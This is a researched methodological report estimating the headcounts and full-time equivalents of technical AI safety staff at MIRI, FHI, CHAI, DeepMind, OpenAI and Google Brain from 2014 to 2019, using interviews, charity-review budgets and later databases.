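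By 2019 Ryan Carey, MIRI's former assistant fellow, was also publishing technical work at FHI, so a cumulative count would include him at both organizations. FHI could have had somewhat more than three technical researchers, because it had doctoral students and research scholars, some of whom chose technical subjects. The number is unlikely to have been much higher, since as late as 2022 FHI's website listed only two people in its AI safety research group, alongside nine research scholars, doctoral scholars and affiliates.

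| Year-end | Technical safety researchers, people | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 to 2 | Low | AI Impacts' description of the work |
| 2015 | 1 to 3 | Low | Interpolation |
| 2016 | 2 to 3 | Medium | Named researchers, without associates |
| 2017 | 2 to 4 | Medium | Named researchers, without interns |
| 2018 | 2 to 5 | Low | Named researchers, allowing for students |
| 2019 | 3 to 6 | Low | Named researchers, allowing for students |

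These figures count people, not FTEs. The FTE totals would be lower, perhaps by a quarter, because researchers at FHI moved between subjects more freely than those at MIRI. The ranges are wide in relative terms, but an error of two people at FHI would make little difference to a total of about 50. Counting all of FHI's research staff as technical would be a much larger error, because it would add GovAI's five researchers in 2018 as well as the people who worked on biology and ethics.

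### CHAI: students, interns and visiting names

The best figure for CHAI comes from Daniel Filan, who was a doctoral student there and estimated that it had 8 to 11 full-time equivalents at Berkeley in 2018. He was well placed to know who was working on safety and roughly how much of their time they spent on it, which university websites seldom show, but the estimate is still one person's judgement.

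Some of that uncertainty is unavoidable at a university. New doctoral students start in late summer, so a December count includes people who weren't there in June. They also spend much of their early time on courses and teaching. If three new students each gave half their week to safety research, the headcount would rise by three and the FTE total by 1.5, half the width of Filan's range. If two older students who had worked on safety full time graduated that same summer, the headcount would still rise by one, but the FTE total would fall by 0.5.

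Summer interns change the headcount more, but for a shorter time, as they did at MIRI. CHAI also had interns in 2018, and MIRI's interns joined them for a research workshop.

The affiliated professors affect headcounts much more than FTEs. When CHAI opened in 2016, it had four professors at Berkeley, including Russell, and four more at Cornell and the University of Michigan. They add eight people to a headcount, which is as many as the low end of Filan's range in FTEs. But all of them had other research and teaching, and if each gave CHAI a tenth of their time, they would add 0.8 FTE. Filan's figure covers only Berkeley, so it would exclude half of that.

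A later version of the staff list suggests how much difference the unit can make. In 2022 CHAI's website listed eight researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns, 40 people in all. If the researchers worked full time, the students half time and the interns for three months of the year, the total would be

8 + (21 × 0.5) + (11 × 0.25) ≈ 21 FTE.

The centre was much larger by then, so neither number is a good estimate for 2018. The ratio between them is more useful, since it suggests that a count of names at CHAI could be about twice the number of full-time equivalents, a much bigger gap than at MIRI.

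Estimates for the other years have to rely on Filan's figure and other evidence of the centre's growth. In early 2017 AI Impacts still listed it as a new centre and warned that slow hiring could limit its spending. Its budget rose again in 2019. Its staff probably grew too, but the extra money could also have paid for workshops, travel or higher salaries.

| Year-end | Technical safety research at Berkeley, FTE | Confidence | Main evidence |
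|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 to 5 | Low | Centre four months old; Russell's existing group |
| 2017 | 5 to 9 | Low | Growth between opening and Filan's estimate |
| 2018 | 8 to 11 | Medium | Filan's estimate |
| 2019 | 9 to 15 | Low | Filan's estimate, allowing for growth |

These figures are in FTE, so they are not directly comparable with the headcounts for MIRI and FHI. Converting Filan's 8 to 11 FTE into a headcount requires guessing how many people shared the work. If they gave two thirds of their time on average, there were 12 to 17 of them. By headcount, CHAI might then look larger than MIRI at the end of 2018, although in FTE it was probably a little smaller.

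## Counting safety staff inside DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain

The company teams are harder to count because safety was only a small part of each laboratory's work, and a full staff list wouldn't show who worked on it. In mid-2017 Dario Amodei said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) that OpenAI had about 55 staff and that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano.

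OpenAI's mission makes it easy to count too many of its staff as safety researchers. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on the safety team, described that mission as building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Counting everyone at OpenAI in 2017 would have added 53 people to a field that Wiblin put at fewer than 100.

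### Farquhar's estimates for the end of 2016

The earliest company figures come from Farquhar's 2017 survey of the field's budgets, which AI Impacts republished. He included projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety and others that people in the field pointed out to him. When an organization worked only partly on safety, he estimated the share from its mix of projects. He tried to count money in the year the work happened, because a grant announced in one year often paid for research in the next.

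The companies published no safety budgets, so Farquhar estimated their spending from staff time. He used conversations to estimate how much time researchers spent on safety, then multiplied that by an assumed $300,000 per researcher.

He estimated that DeepMind had 3 to 4 FTE at the end of 2016, which probably made it the second-largest technical safety group after MIRI, with its seven research fellows. He wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs".

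In a footnote, Farquhar said he had relied on anecdotal hiring information and that DeepMind had not confirmed the number. The footnote follows the figures for all three laboratories, and nothing suggests that those for OpenAI and Google Brain were more reliable. He also described his views as tentative and said a small amount of new information could change them significantly.

The phrase about OpenAI and Google Brain could mean 0.5 to 1.5 FTE at each laboratory or at the two combined. The three companies had 4 to 7 FTE in total under the first reading and 3.5 to 5.5 under the second. The survey put industry spending at $1.6 million for 2016, enough for about 5.3 FTE at $300,000 per researcher. That is close to the middle of the higher range and almost at the top of the lower one, so the first reading fits somewhat better.

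Amodei's career supports the same conclusion. He joined OpenAI in about July 2016 and worked mainly on safety, so he alone probably accounted for nearly one FTE. If the two laboratories had at most 1.5 FTEs between them, that would leave little for Google Brain, where his *Concrete Problems* co-author Chris Olah still worked. Neither argument is conclusive, because the spending figure may include other companies and is based on Farquhar's guesses.

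The date matters even more for DeepMind, because most of its new safety staff arrived so late in 2016. Suppose that one researcher was there all year and three more started at the beginning of December. The year-end count would be 4 FTE, but the work done during 2016 would come to only

1 + (3 × 1/12) = 1.25 FTE-years.

Both numbers are correct, but someone who wants to know how much safety research DeepMind did in 2016 should use the second.

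### Building a range from names

A count for 2017 to 2019 has to start from the names of individual researchers. The procedure is similar to the one for MIRI, but it produces a range because many researchers' roles are unclear.

1. Collect the authors of the laboratory's safety papers. Add people named in team announcements, job advertisements, staff biographies and interviews.
2. Find out where each person worked on the date of the count.
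3. Count those whose stated job was safety research or engineering. This is the lower bound.
4. Estimate what share of a full-time week each of the other co-authors gave to safety, and add the shares to the lower bound. This gives the upper bound.
5. Compare the range with any number that a member of the team has given.

If *L* people have safety as their stated job and the other co-authors give shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the upper bound is

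*U* = *L* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …

A researcher who helped with one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on other topics might count as 0.1 or 0.2 of a full-time safety researcher. Counting every co-author as full-time is probably the easiest way to overstate the size of a company's safety team.

The true number can be above the upper bound *U*, because a new engineer may not appear on a paper for a year, or below the lower bound *L*, if someone on the list has left.

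Counting by job title can also miss safety researchers. A Future of Life Institute biography (2017), written for a conference that January, describes Amodei only as a research scientist at OpenAI. By November, his title in TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) was "Team Lead for Safety Research". A search for people with "safety" in their titles would have missed him at the start of the year, although he was already working mainly on safety. The January biography also mentions his work on *Concrete Problems*, which is a better clue to his research focus than his title.

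Job advertisements show that a team exists and what kind of people it wants, but they are poor evidence of its size because one advertisement may lead to several hires or to none. Counting vacancies as staff would have been a mistake at DeepMind, where the researcher Jan Leike said that the technical safety team would have liked to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning, but that too few of them were interested in safety.

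Engineers should stay in the count. Ziegler estimated that about three quarters of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: building models, running experiments and fixing bugs. He mostly implemented other people's ideas but made many of the day-to-day research decisions himself.

### One paper with six authors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint paper by DeepMind and OpenAI researchers, is a good test of the procedure. Reinforcement learning trains a system, or agent, to earn as much reward as it can. Programmers normally have to specify what earns a reward, which is difficult for a task such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In this project, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions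 served as the agent's reward.

The paper has six authors.

| Author | Position in mid-2017 | Was safety their stated job? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI safety team | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI safety team | Yes |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind technical safety team | Yes |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Unclear from the paper alone |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind co-founder | No, he had wider duties |
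| Tom Brown | Google Brain by August 2017 | Unclear |

The lower bound is two people for OpenAI, the same number Amodei gave in his interview, and one for DeepMind. Counting Martic as one full-time person and Legg as a tenth of one raises DeepMind's upper bound to 2.1, below the 3 to 4 FTE that Farquhar had estimated half a year earlier. Most of the gap probably comes from people who worked on other projects. Laurent Orseau, for example, co-wrote DeepMind and FHI's paper on interrupting learning agents. If he was working on safety full time, adding him would raise the upper bound to 3.1.

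Brown's case shows why every affiliation needs a date. Wiblin describes all the paper's authors as DeepMind or OpenAI researchers, but Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists Brown under Google Brain at a workshop on 10 August 2017. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had not included him in OpenAI's safety team. By 2020 Brown was working at OpenAI full time. A count for the end of 2017 would therefore put him at Google Brain if it used the workshop list, but might put him at OpenAI if it relied on the paper or a 2020 biography.

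### DeepMind: a team that grew out of sight

The size of DeepMind's safety team after 2016 is the most uncertain of the three, because its researchers described the team without giving a number. Leike said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the technical safety team was very small when he applied and that DeepMind was just building it up. When Wiblin asked whether he had many safety colleagues or just a handful, Leike said there were not that many yet.

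The interview came out in March 2018 but probably took place several months earlier. Leike said that DeepMind had "just recently" released the joint paper with OpenAI, and Wiblin mentioned speaking to Amodei a couple of months before, for an interview that was published in July 2017. Leike's description of a small team therefore fits the second half of 2017 better than spring 2018.

By December 2019, DeepMind's technical AGI safety team consisted of roughly three smaller teams, according to Jan Leike in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). One modelled the incentives an agent would have in different situations. Another studied how DeepMind's most advanced agents made decisions, by watching their behaviour and looking inside their neural networks. Leike led the third, which tried to extend learning rewards from human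 feedback to harder tasks.

If each of the three had three to six people, the whole team had 9 to 18. Leike gave no figures, so the range of three to six is an assumption about the usual size of a research group. The total excludes the ethics and policy teams he also mentioned, because they did not do technical safety research.

Other technical groups are harder to exclude. Leike said that people elsewhere in DeepMind worked on verifying neural networks, interpretability (finding out how a network reaches its answers) and robustness to adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a system fail). By late 2018 DeepMind had a separate Safe and Robust AI team for some of this work. The estimates below cover only the technical AGI safety team and its predecessor, so they are low under a broader definition of safety.

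Mindermann's hand count of September 2018 found 37 safety-focused researchers outside MIRI. Subtracting about six at OpenAI, 8 to 11 at CHAI and 2 to 5 at FHI leaves 15 to 21 for DeepMind, Google Brain and every smaller group, which is a rough upper limit for DeepMind and Google Brain combined. The subtraction mixes headcounts with full-time equivalents at CHAI, so the result could easily be off by several people. Still, DeepMind is unlikely to have had 20 safety specialists at the time, because that would leave almost nobody for the many small university projects.

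The confidence levels have the same meanings as those for MIRI, FHI and CHAI.

| Year-end | DeepMind's technical safety staff | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 to 4 FTE, perhaps 3 to 5 people | Medium | Farquhar's unconfirmed estimate |
| 2017 | 4 to 8 people | Low | Leike's description of a small team |
| 2018 | 6 to 14 people | Low | Interpolation, with a ceiling from Mindermann's count |
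| 2019 | 9 to 18 people | Low | Three smaller teams of assumed size |

The ranges for neighbouring years overlap, so they don't show how fast the team grew in any one year. It very probably grew between 2016 and 2019, since four people are unlikely to have been divided into three teams, each with its own research programme.

### OpenAI: two people, then six, then several teams

Members of OpenAI's safety team gave headcounts for 2017 and 2018. In mid-2017, Amodei said the team had two people, that a third would join within a few weeks, and that OpenAI was trying to hire more.

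The team of Amodei and Christiano amounted to slightly less than two FTEs. Amodei also spent some of his time on strategy, such as how laboratories might cooperate with each other and with policymakers, and on general machine-learning research to keep up with the field. If he spent four fifths of his time on safety research and Christiano spent all of his, the total was 1.8 FTEs.

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published on 2 November 2018, Ziegler said that the team was "like six people", with a couple more joining soon. He was a member and had been there for about four months, so he was well placed to know, but he was plainly giving a rough number in conversation.

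The names in the interview support Ziegler's total of six. They include five people whose stated job was safety: Ziegler, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Josh Achiam and Amodei. Ziegler's fellow guest, Catherine Olsson, said Amodei led the team.

A count based on the team's best-known research of 2018 would have included fewer of them. That research was about two related ideas for supervising an AI system whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly.

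Christiano's idea was *amplification*. As Ziegler described it, a person gets ten minutes to answer a hard question, such as whether a transit system's design is good. They can pass smaller questions, perhaps about its cost or economic benefits, to other people, who also get ten minutes each and can divide their questions further. This tree of people could in principle reason about problems none of them could solve alone. The team wanted to train machine-learning systems to imitate the people in the tree and predict its final answer, so that nobody would have to assemble one.

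Irving proposed *debate*, in which an AI system learns by arguing against a copy of itself before a human judge. Each side can point out flaws in the other's argument, which may let the judge choose the better answer to a question they could not have answered alone.

A search for work on these ideas quickly finds Christiano and Irving, but it could easily miss Achiam or a recently hired engineer like Ziegler. Ziegler said that one researcher, or "one researcher and a half", had worked on many of the team's projects, so a project's author list might include only a small part of the team. In the autumn of 2018, the team's largest project was a newer one, with about four people using human feedback to train systems that work with natural language. It had no major results yet, so a count of authors at that time would have shown little sign of it.

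By the end of the year the total was probably between seven and ten. The couple of new people would bring the six to about eight, and OpenAI had also just hired Olah and his collaborator Ludwig Schubert to work on interpretability. The range allows for the possibility that Ziegler had already counted one of them.

The evidence for 2019 consists mostly of team names. In an interview with Arden Koehler from about the spring of 2020, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez described four safety teams at OpenAI:

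- Reflection, which Christiano led, worked on how systems can learn what people want from their feedback.
- Clarity worked on interpretability and had built a collection of images showing what the parts of well-known neural networks respond to.
- Another team studied safe exploration, or how a system can learn about its surroundings without doing damage along the way.
- Foresight, which was Hernandez's own team, studied general trends in machine learning, such as how language models improve as they get larger.

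Hernandez mentioned three physicists on Foresight, so the team had at least three members. If each of the four teams had three to five people, they had 12 to 20 in total. The number at the end of 2019 could have been a little lower, because Hernandez was speaking a few months later.

Foresight is also a borderline case. Hernandez presented it as a safety team and argued that predicting what AI systems will do makes them both safer and more capable. A count based on laboratories' own labels would include it, but a count limited to teams whose papers are mainly about preventing harm might not. Excluding it lowers the total by at least three people.

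Daniel Filan, who worked on similar problems at nearby Berkeley and had estimated CHAI's size from the inside, remarked in 2019 that he might not be able to name everyone on OpenAI's safety team. If he could have missed people, a list drawn from papers and biographies almost certainly does, so a count of names for 2019 is best used as a minimum.

| Year-end | OpenAI's technical safety staff | Confidence | Main evidence |
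|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 to 2 people, 0.5 to 1.5 FTE | Medium | Farquhar's estimate; Amodei's start date |
| 2017 | 3 to 5 people | Medium | Amodei's two, a third about to start, and further hiring |
| 2018 | 7 to 10 people | Medium | Ziegler's six, plus known arrivals |
| 2019 | 10 to 18 people | Low | Four teams of assumed size, allowing for growth in early 2020 |

### Google Brain: almost nobody, or about ten

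The count at Google Brain depends much more on how safety is defined than on finding the right names. Olsson had moved there from OpenAI and worked as a research software engineer on a team led by Ian Goodfellow. When Wiblin asked her in 2018 what safety work Google Brain did, she said there was "really not much happening" among people who described their own work as AI safety, but a good deal under a broader definition that includes research giving people more control over what AI systems do and more assurance about how they will behave.

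Her examples of the second kind included Olah's interpretability work and research on robustness, privacy and fairness. Some of the groups that generated music and art were studying how to learn from people's preferences, similar to the OpenAI safety team's work with backflips. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) also told engineers that some research teams worked on related problems without seeing themselves as focused on AI safety.

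Olsson described her group as eight to ten people working on similar problems. Goodfellow's team studied adversarial machine learning, including *adversarial examples*, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that make a program misidentify what it shows.

Besides robustness, that team also researched generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. The two are trained against each other to make the artificial data more convincing, and this research can have nothing to do with safety. If a third of the team's effort went into such work, its eight to ten people would contribute about 5 to 7 FTE to safety, even under the broad definition.

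There are good arguments for counting robustness and interpretability work. Olsson saw adversarial examples as evidence that current systems do not learn the concepts people hope they are learning, a problem that would matter much more in a powerful system. Ziegler divided safety into giving a system the right objective and making sure it pursues that objective reliably, and he placed adversarial examples in the second part. Amodei, who headed OpenAI's safety team, said in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that he wanted more research on adversarial examples and on transparency, or understanding how a system reaches its answers.

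*Conversation with Dario Amodei* raises the objection that companies already want their products to behave as intended, so they may do this research without any concern about long-term risks. Amodei replied that the work has short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. His argument is a reason to value the research, but it doesn't show that the people doing it belong to a small, neglected field. Olsson said that "many many researchers" were already working on adversarial examples. If the count includes everyone at Google Brain who studied them, it should also include those researchers at other companies and universities, and the field's total would then be far above the published figures.

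She also thought it very unlikely that anyone would attack a real system by slightly changing every pixel of an image, and she described the task as a toy problem that helps researchers develop better concepts. Someone counting safety staff could reasonably include that work as groundwork for safety or exclude it as ordinary machine learning.

Reviewers of the field faced the same difficulty. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long survey of the field's research, describes interpretability and adversarial examples as relevant but barely covers them, mainly because its author had not followed those areas. A count of the researchers whose work appears in the review would include few people at Google Brain, and might greatly understate how many there did relevant research.

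Farquhar's rule of counting people by stated purpose is better for comparing Google Brain with the totals published at the time, but it requires knowing why people chose their research. Olsson would probably be counted, because she wanted her career to address the long-term effects of AI and gave public advice on how to enter the field. A colleague who ran the same experiments out of scientific curiosity would not be counted.

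| Rule for Google Brain | End of 2016 | End of 2017 | End of 2018 | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as the stated purpose | 0.5 to 1.5 FTE | 0 to 2 people | 0 to 2 people | 0 to 2 people |
| Robustness and interpretability included | No usable figure | 5 to 15 people | 8 to 15 people | 5 to 15 people |

Only the broad figure for 2018 is based on an insider's number. It adds at most five people to Olsson's group, to cover interpretability and learning from human preferences. The broad figures for 2017 and 2019 are guesses based on the one for 2018. Confidence is low for all the figures in the table, though the narrow count was very probably small in every year.

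Whichever rule a reader chooses has to apply to all three companies. Olah did interpretability research at Google Brain, where almost nobody was called a safety researcher, and in late 2018 he moved to OpenAI, where the same kind of research became the work of a safety team. A count based on each company's labels would show the field gaining a researcher when he had only changed employers. The broad rule avoids that error, but it also includes DeepMind's Safe and Robust AI team and the company's other researchers on verification and interpretability, for whom there is no public headcount.

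## Turning charity-review budgets into staff estimates

When a staff list is missing or incomplete, the number of staff can be estimated from the budget, because research groups spend most of their money on people. The fullest set of budgets comes from Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in professional investing, who reviewed AI safety organizations every December from 2016 to 2019 on an online forum for effective altruists.

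Larks wrote for donors and compared the job to a stock analyst's. Each year Larks read the papers an organization had published, judged how useful they were and weighed that against its spending. A group that did strong research on a small budget would probably make good use of another donation. Larks also compared each group's savings with its next budget to see how soon it would need money.

Most of the figures came from the organizations themselves. CHAI shared detailed accounts in 2018, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge gave only very rough numbers. Larks also sent many organizations a draft of the section about them. Larks had personal ties to some of them, including an early summer fellowship at MIRI and a past job application to FHI. These ties could have affected how Larks judged the research, but probably not the spending totals.

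The reviews rarely include staff numbers. In the first one, Larks urged every organization to publish a yearly table of its income, spending and number of employees, but most of the later entries still list only financial figures. Anyone who wants to know how many people that money paid for needs a staff count from another source.

### Spending at MIRI and CHAI

| Year | MIRI | CHAI | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
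| 2015 | $1.65 million | Not yet founded | 2016 |
| 2016 | $1.75 million | No figure; opened in August | 2016 |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | No figure | 2017 |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $1.45 million | 2019 |
| 2019 | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | 2019 |
| 2020 (planned) | $6.8 million | $2.15 million | 2019 |

The 2018 spending figures come from the 2019 edition because in the 2018 edition Larks gave only the two organizations' plans for 2019. The 2019 figures are not quite final, since the year had not ended. MIRI's chief operating officer told a reader that MIRI's total for the year would be under $6 million but definitely over $5.5 million.

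Planned budgets were a poor guide to spending. In the 2018 edition, Larks gave 2019 budgets of about $4.8 million for MIRI and $3 million for CHAI. MIRI spent a quarter more than planned, and CHAI spent a third less. CHAI therefore spent a third as much as MIRI, although its planned budget was more than 60% of MIRI's.

No single correction would fix the plans, because some were too low and others too high. MIRI had raised its target repeatedly, and at the end of 2017 it was aiming for only $3.5 million in 2019. Ought, a small San Francisco group that tested Paul Christiano's ideas about supervising AI, planned to spend about $1 million in 2019 and did. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studied several kinds of disaster, hoped to spend about $500,000 a year but spent $250,000. Its plan depended on donations it had not yet raised, so it was closer to a fundraising target than a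 forecast.

### FHI and the companies

The other four organizations are mostly blank.

| Organization | 2016 edition | 2017 edition | 2018 edition | 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | £1.1 million spent (about $1.38 million) | Left out at its own request | No reply about donations; a $13.4 million grant over three years | No reply about donations |
| OpenAI | Own entry; $1 billion pledged to the whole company | Research only | Own entry, no safety budget | Own entry, no safety budget |
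| DeepMind | Research only | Research only | Own entry, no safety budget | Own entry, no safety budget |
| Google Brain | Named for its part in *Concrete Problems* | Not named | Own entry, no safety budget | Named once, in passing |

FHI did not supply figures in later years, but it did supply one for 2016, so it had no fixed policy of withholding them. Larks guessed that FHI lacked talented people more than money, which would have given it little reason to answer questions from small donors.

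Larks did not need the companies' safety budgets because the reviews advised individual donors, who Larks thought could do little for a team inside Google or one as well funded as OpenAI's. The blanks mean that Larks had no figure to report, not that the companies spent nothing, so any comparison with the nonprofits is incomplete.

Larks's coverage of Google Brain depended on which research Larks chose to include. All three pieces in the 2018 entry were about adversarial examples, so Larks was in effect using a broad definition of safety that year. In 2019 Google Brain had no entry. Larks mentioned it only as the employer of researchers who had helped with an article on careers in information security, and a reader questioned even that. Someone who used the reviews as a list of employers might conclude that Google Brain started safety work in 2018 and stopped in 2019.

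### From dollars to researchers

The conversion first divides one year's spending by the staff count for that year to get a cost per researcher. It then divides another year's spending by that cost to estimate that year's staff.

For CHAI in 2018, the only good staff figure is Daniel Filan's estimate of 8 to 11 FTE at Berkeley:

$1.45 million ÷ 11 ≈ $132,000 per FTE

$1.45 million ÷ 8 ≈ $181,000 per FTE

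At those costs, the $2.0 million CHAI spent in 2019 would have paid for about 11 to 15 FTE. This agrees with the earlier estimate of 9 to 15 FTE for that year, but the agreement is weak evidence because both ranges start from Filan's figure. Using the planned $3 million instead would overstate the staff at 17 to 23 FTE.

MIRI's staff counts come from names and announcements rather than its budget, so they can be used to test budget-based estimates. MIRI had seven researchers at the end of 2016. Larks put its spending that year at $1.75 million, and AI Impacts reported a budget of the same size, which works out to $250,000 per researcher. At that rate, the $1.9 million MIRI spent in 2017 would have paid for 7.6 researchers, but the best estimate for the end of that year is 11.

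The same test is possible for each pair of years from 2015 to 2019.

| Year of the ratio | Cost per researcher | Next year's spending | Researchers predicted | Researchers counted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $275,000 | $1.75 million | 6.4 | 7 | −0.6 |
| 2016 | $250,000 | $1.9 million | 7.6 | 11 | −3.4 |
| 2017 | $173,000 | $3.75 million | 21.7 | 14 | +7.7 |
| 2018 | $268,000 | $6.0 million | 22.4 | 19 | +3.4 |

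The ratio worked for 2016, when MIRI hardly changed. In each later year, its estimate was off by at least three people, first too low and then too high. The average error over the four years was 3.8 people, slightly worse than the average error of about 3.3 from assuming that MIRI's research team stayed the same size from one year to the next.

Some of the error could come from the staff counts, which are uncertain by about one person in 2017 and 2018. If MIRI had 13 researchers at the end of 2018 and spent $5.5 million in 2019, the prediction for 2019 would be almost exactly right. But the prediction for 2018 would be almost five people too high even if MIRI had ten researchers at the end of 2017 and 15 a year later, the most favourable numbers in the two ranges.

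Part of the problem is that someone who joined in October counts as a full person at year-end but adds only three months' pay to that year's budget. MIRI's chief operating officer allowed for this when forecasting costs by assuming that new staff would cost about half their yearly amount in their first year. Using the average of the start-of-year and year-end counts instead of the year-end count reduces the overestimate for 2018 from 55% to 42% but slightly increases the one for 2019, from 18% to 21%.

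The conversion worked better for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which spent about $140,000 in 2018 with one full-time researcher. At that rate, the $250,000 it spent in 2019 would pay for 1.8 people, and it hired a second full-time employee that year. It also used part-timers, so the match is only rough. A group that small probably has few large costs apart from pay.

### Why the cost per researcher changes

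A short formula shows what has to stay constant for the method to work. Let *S* be an organization's yearly spending, *r* the share that goes on researchers' pay, *w* the average cost of employing a researcher, and *E* the number of researchers whom someone else pays. The number of researchers is then

*N* = *rS*/*w* + *E*.

Dividing a budget by a fixed cost per researcher assumes that *r* and *w* do not change and that *E* is zero. Spending on office rent or a large operations team makes the prediction less accurate only if its share of the budget changes from year to year, as it easily can when an organization is growing.

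MIRI's plans for 2020 give an idea of *r*. It expected to spend $3.56 million on its existing research staff, interns and research contractors, and $0.51 million on new researchers, together about 60% of its planned $6.8 million. Other staff accounted for $1.4 million. About $0.8 million was for running costs such as rent, insurance, legal fees and software, and just over half of that was rent.

Office costs can also be uneven from year to year. MIRI's chief operating officer warned that the totals in its audited accounts and its own yearly reviews might differ, partly because the accounts spread the cost of equipment and improvements to a rented office over several years. MIRI left the possible purchase of a new office out of the 2019 budget it gave Larks. Including such a purchase would sharply raise the year's cost per researcher even if nobody joined or left.

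Using the wrong staff number causes a different error. One reader of the 2019 edition divided MIRI's $6 million by 18 staff and got about $333,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff, which lowers the figure to $200,000. The reader then removed rent and other running costs, interns, contractors and future research hires from the 2020 plan and got about $142,000 in pay and related costs per employee, which the chief operating officer called a reasonably good estimate. Any of these amounts could be cited as "the cost of a MIRI employee", and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

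Pay was also rising. MIRI's chief operating officer attributed most of the growth in spending after 2017 to a doubling of the staff. If MIRI had about 15 total employees at the end of 2017, its spending per employee rose from roughly $127,000 that year to $200,000 in 2019. Without that rise, doubling the staff would have increased spending from $1.9 million to only $3.8 million. Raises and engineers' salaries increased *w* in the formula, so each extra dollar paid for less of a researcher's time.

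The most important unknown for CHAI is *E*. Doctoral students often receive their stipends from a university, a government or a private fellowship, so their research adds to the centre's FTE total without appearing in its budget. For example, in 2018 Open Philanthropy committed $1.1 million over five years to fellowships for seven doctoral students in machine learning, or about $31,000 a year each. The fellowships were not specifically for safety research, but a fellow who worked on safety at CHAI would have cost the centre very little.

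If CHAI had 10 FTE in 2018 and other funders paid for four of them, its $1.45 million supported six people at about $242,000 each, including overheads, rather than ten at $145,000. The extra $550,000 it spent in 2019 would then have added 2.3 researchers rather than 3.8. Outside help with staff skews the estimate in the same way. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit, helped CHAI and FHI with tasks that were awkward for a university, such as hiring engineers and assistants.

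Savings and grants can produce much larger errors than any of these, because they may cover several years. MIRI had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2019. Dividing that by its 2018 cost of $268,000 per researcher gives 35 researcher-years, not 35 researchers on staff. MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, which is also the size of a three-year grant it received from Open Philanthropy in 2017. The two are easy to confuse, and treating the grant as one year's budget would make the annual amount three times too high.

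### Using one organization's ratio for another

Using another organization's spending per researcher makes the estimates less accurate. At MIRI's $268,000 per researcher, CHAI's 2018 spending would have paid for 5.4 FTE, well below Filan's estimate. At CHAI's $132,000 to $181,000, MIRI would have had 21 to 28 researchers that year instead of about 14. CHAI's figure is in FTE and MIRI's is a headcount, but that difference is too small to explain the discrepancy.

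This method works even worse for FHI, because most of its researchers worked on other subjects. Dividing FHI's $1.38 million in 2016 by MIRI's cost per researcher that year, $250,000, gives 5.5 technical safety researchers, but FHI had only two or three. The grant reported in 2018 leads to a larger overestimate. Larks described it as largely for AI safety research, and it came to about $4.5 million a year, enough for 17 researchers at MIRI's 2018 cost, whereas counting names gives two to five. Some of the money went to other kinds of work, and FHI did not have to spend it evenly over time.

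A budget is more useful for ruling out a high staff count than for estimating the actual one. Even at only $100,000 per employee, $3.75 million could have paid for at most 37 MIRI employees in 2018, including operations staff. MIRI's tax return sets a tighter limit of 26 employees. CHAI's budget doesn't provide even a loose limit, because it doesn't show how many of the centre's students received stipends from other sources.

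## Checking against databases built later

Issa Rice and Stephen McAleese have each built a database of the field, but neither gives a usable headcount for the years before 2020 as it stands. Rice's database lists people by name, often with the dates of their jobs, but it includes far too many people. McAleese's has a staff figure for each organization and a curve for the size of the field in every year back to 2010, but he worked out the early part of the curve from recent staff numbers.

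### Who gets onto Rice's lists

Rice began the AI Watch database in October 2017 and writes on its *About* page that it has no firm criteria for inclusion. For individuals, Rice looked for original public work on AI safety, such as a paper, a blog post or a substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice also added people in general jobs such as office management, but doubted whether this was ideal.

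Rice used a separate rule for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. If it was possible to tell who worked on safety, Rice tried to list only those people, and otherwise listed everyone. Companies that revealed less about their safety teams were therefore likely to have longer lists.

In the version last updated on 16 June 2024, Rice, in *AI Watch*, had the following numbers of people for the six organizations.

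| Organization | Names | Examples of people who do not belong in a technical count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 363 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk |
| MIRI | 185 | Malo Bourgon (operations), Peter Thiel (an early donor) |
| CHAI | 122 | Lara Buchak (a philosopher), Brian Christian (a writer) |
| Google DeepMind | 91 | Demis Hassabis, Christiana Figueres (a former UN climate official) |
| FHI | 71 | Piers Millett (biological risks), Jade Leung (AI governance) |
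| Google Brain | 6 | None obvious |

Rice plainly added everyone at OpenAI to its list. DeepMind's list mixes safety researchers, such as Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, with others such as John Jumper, who is known for work on protein folding. If the table is read as a ranking, OpenAI comes first by a wide margin and DeepMind falls behind CHAI, mostly because of how well Rice could separate safety staff from their colleagues.

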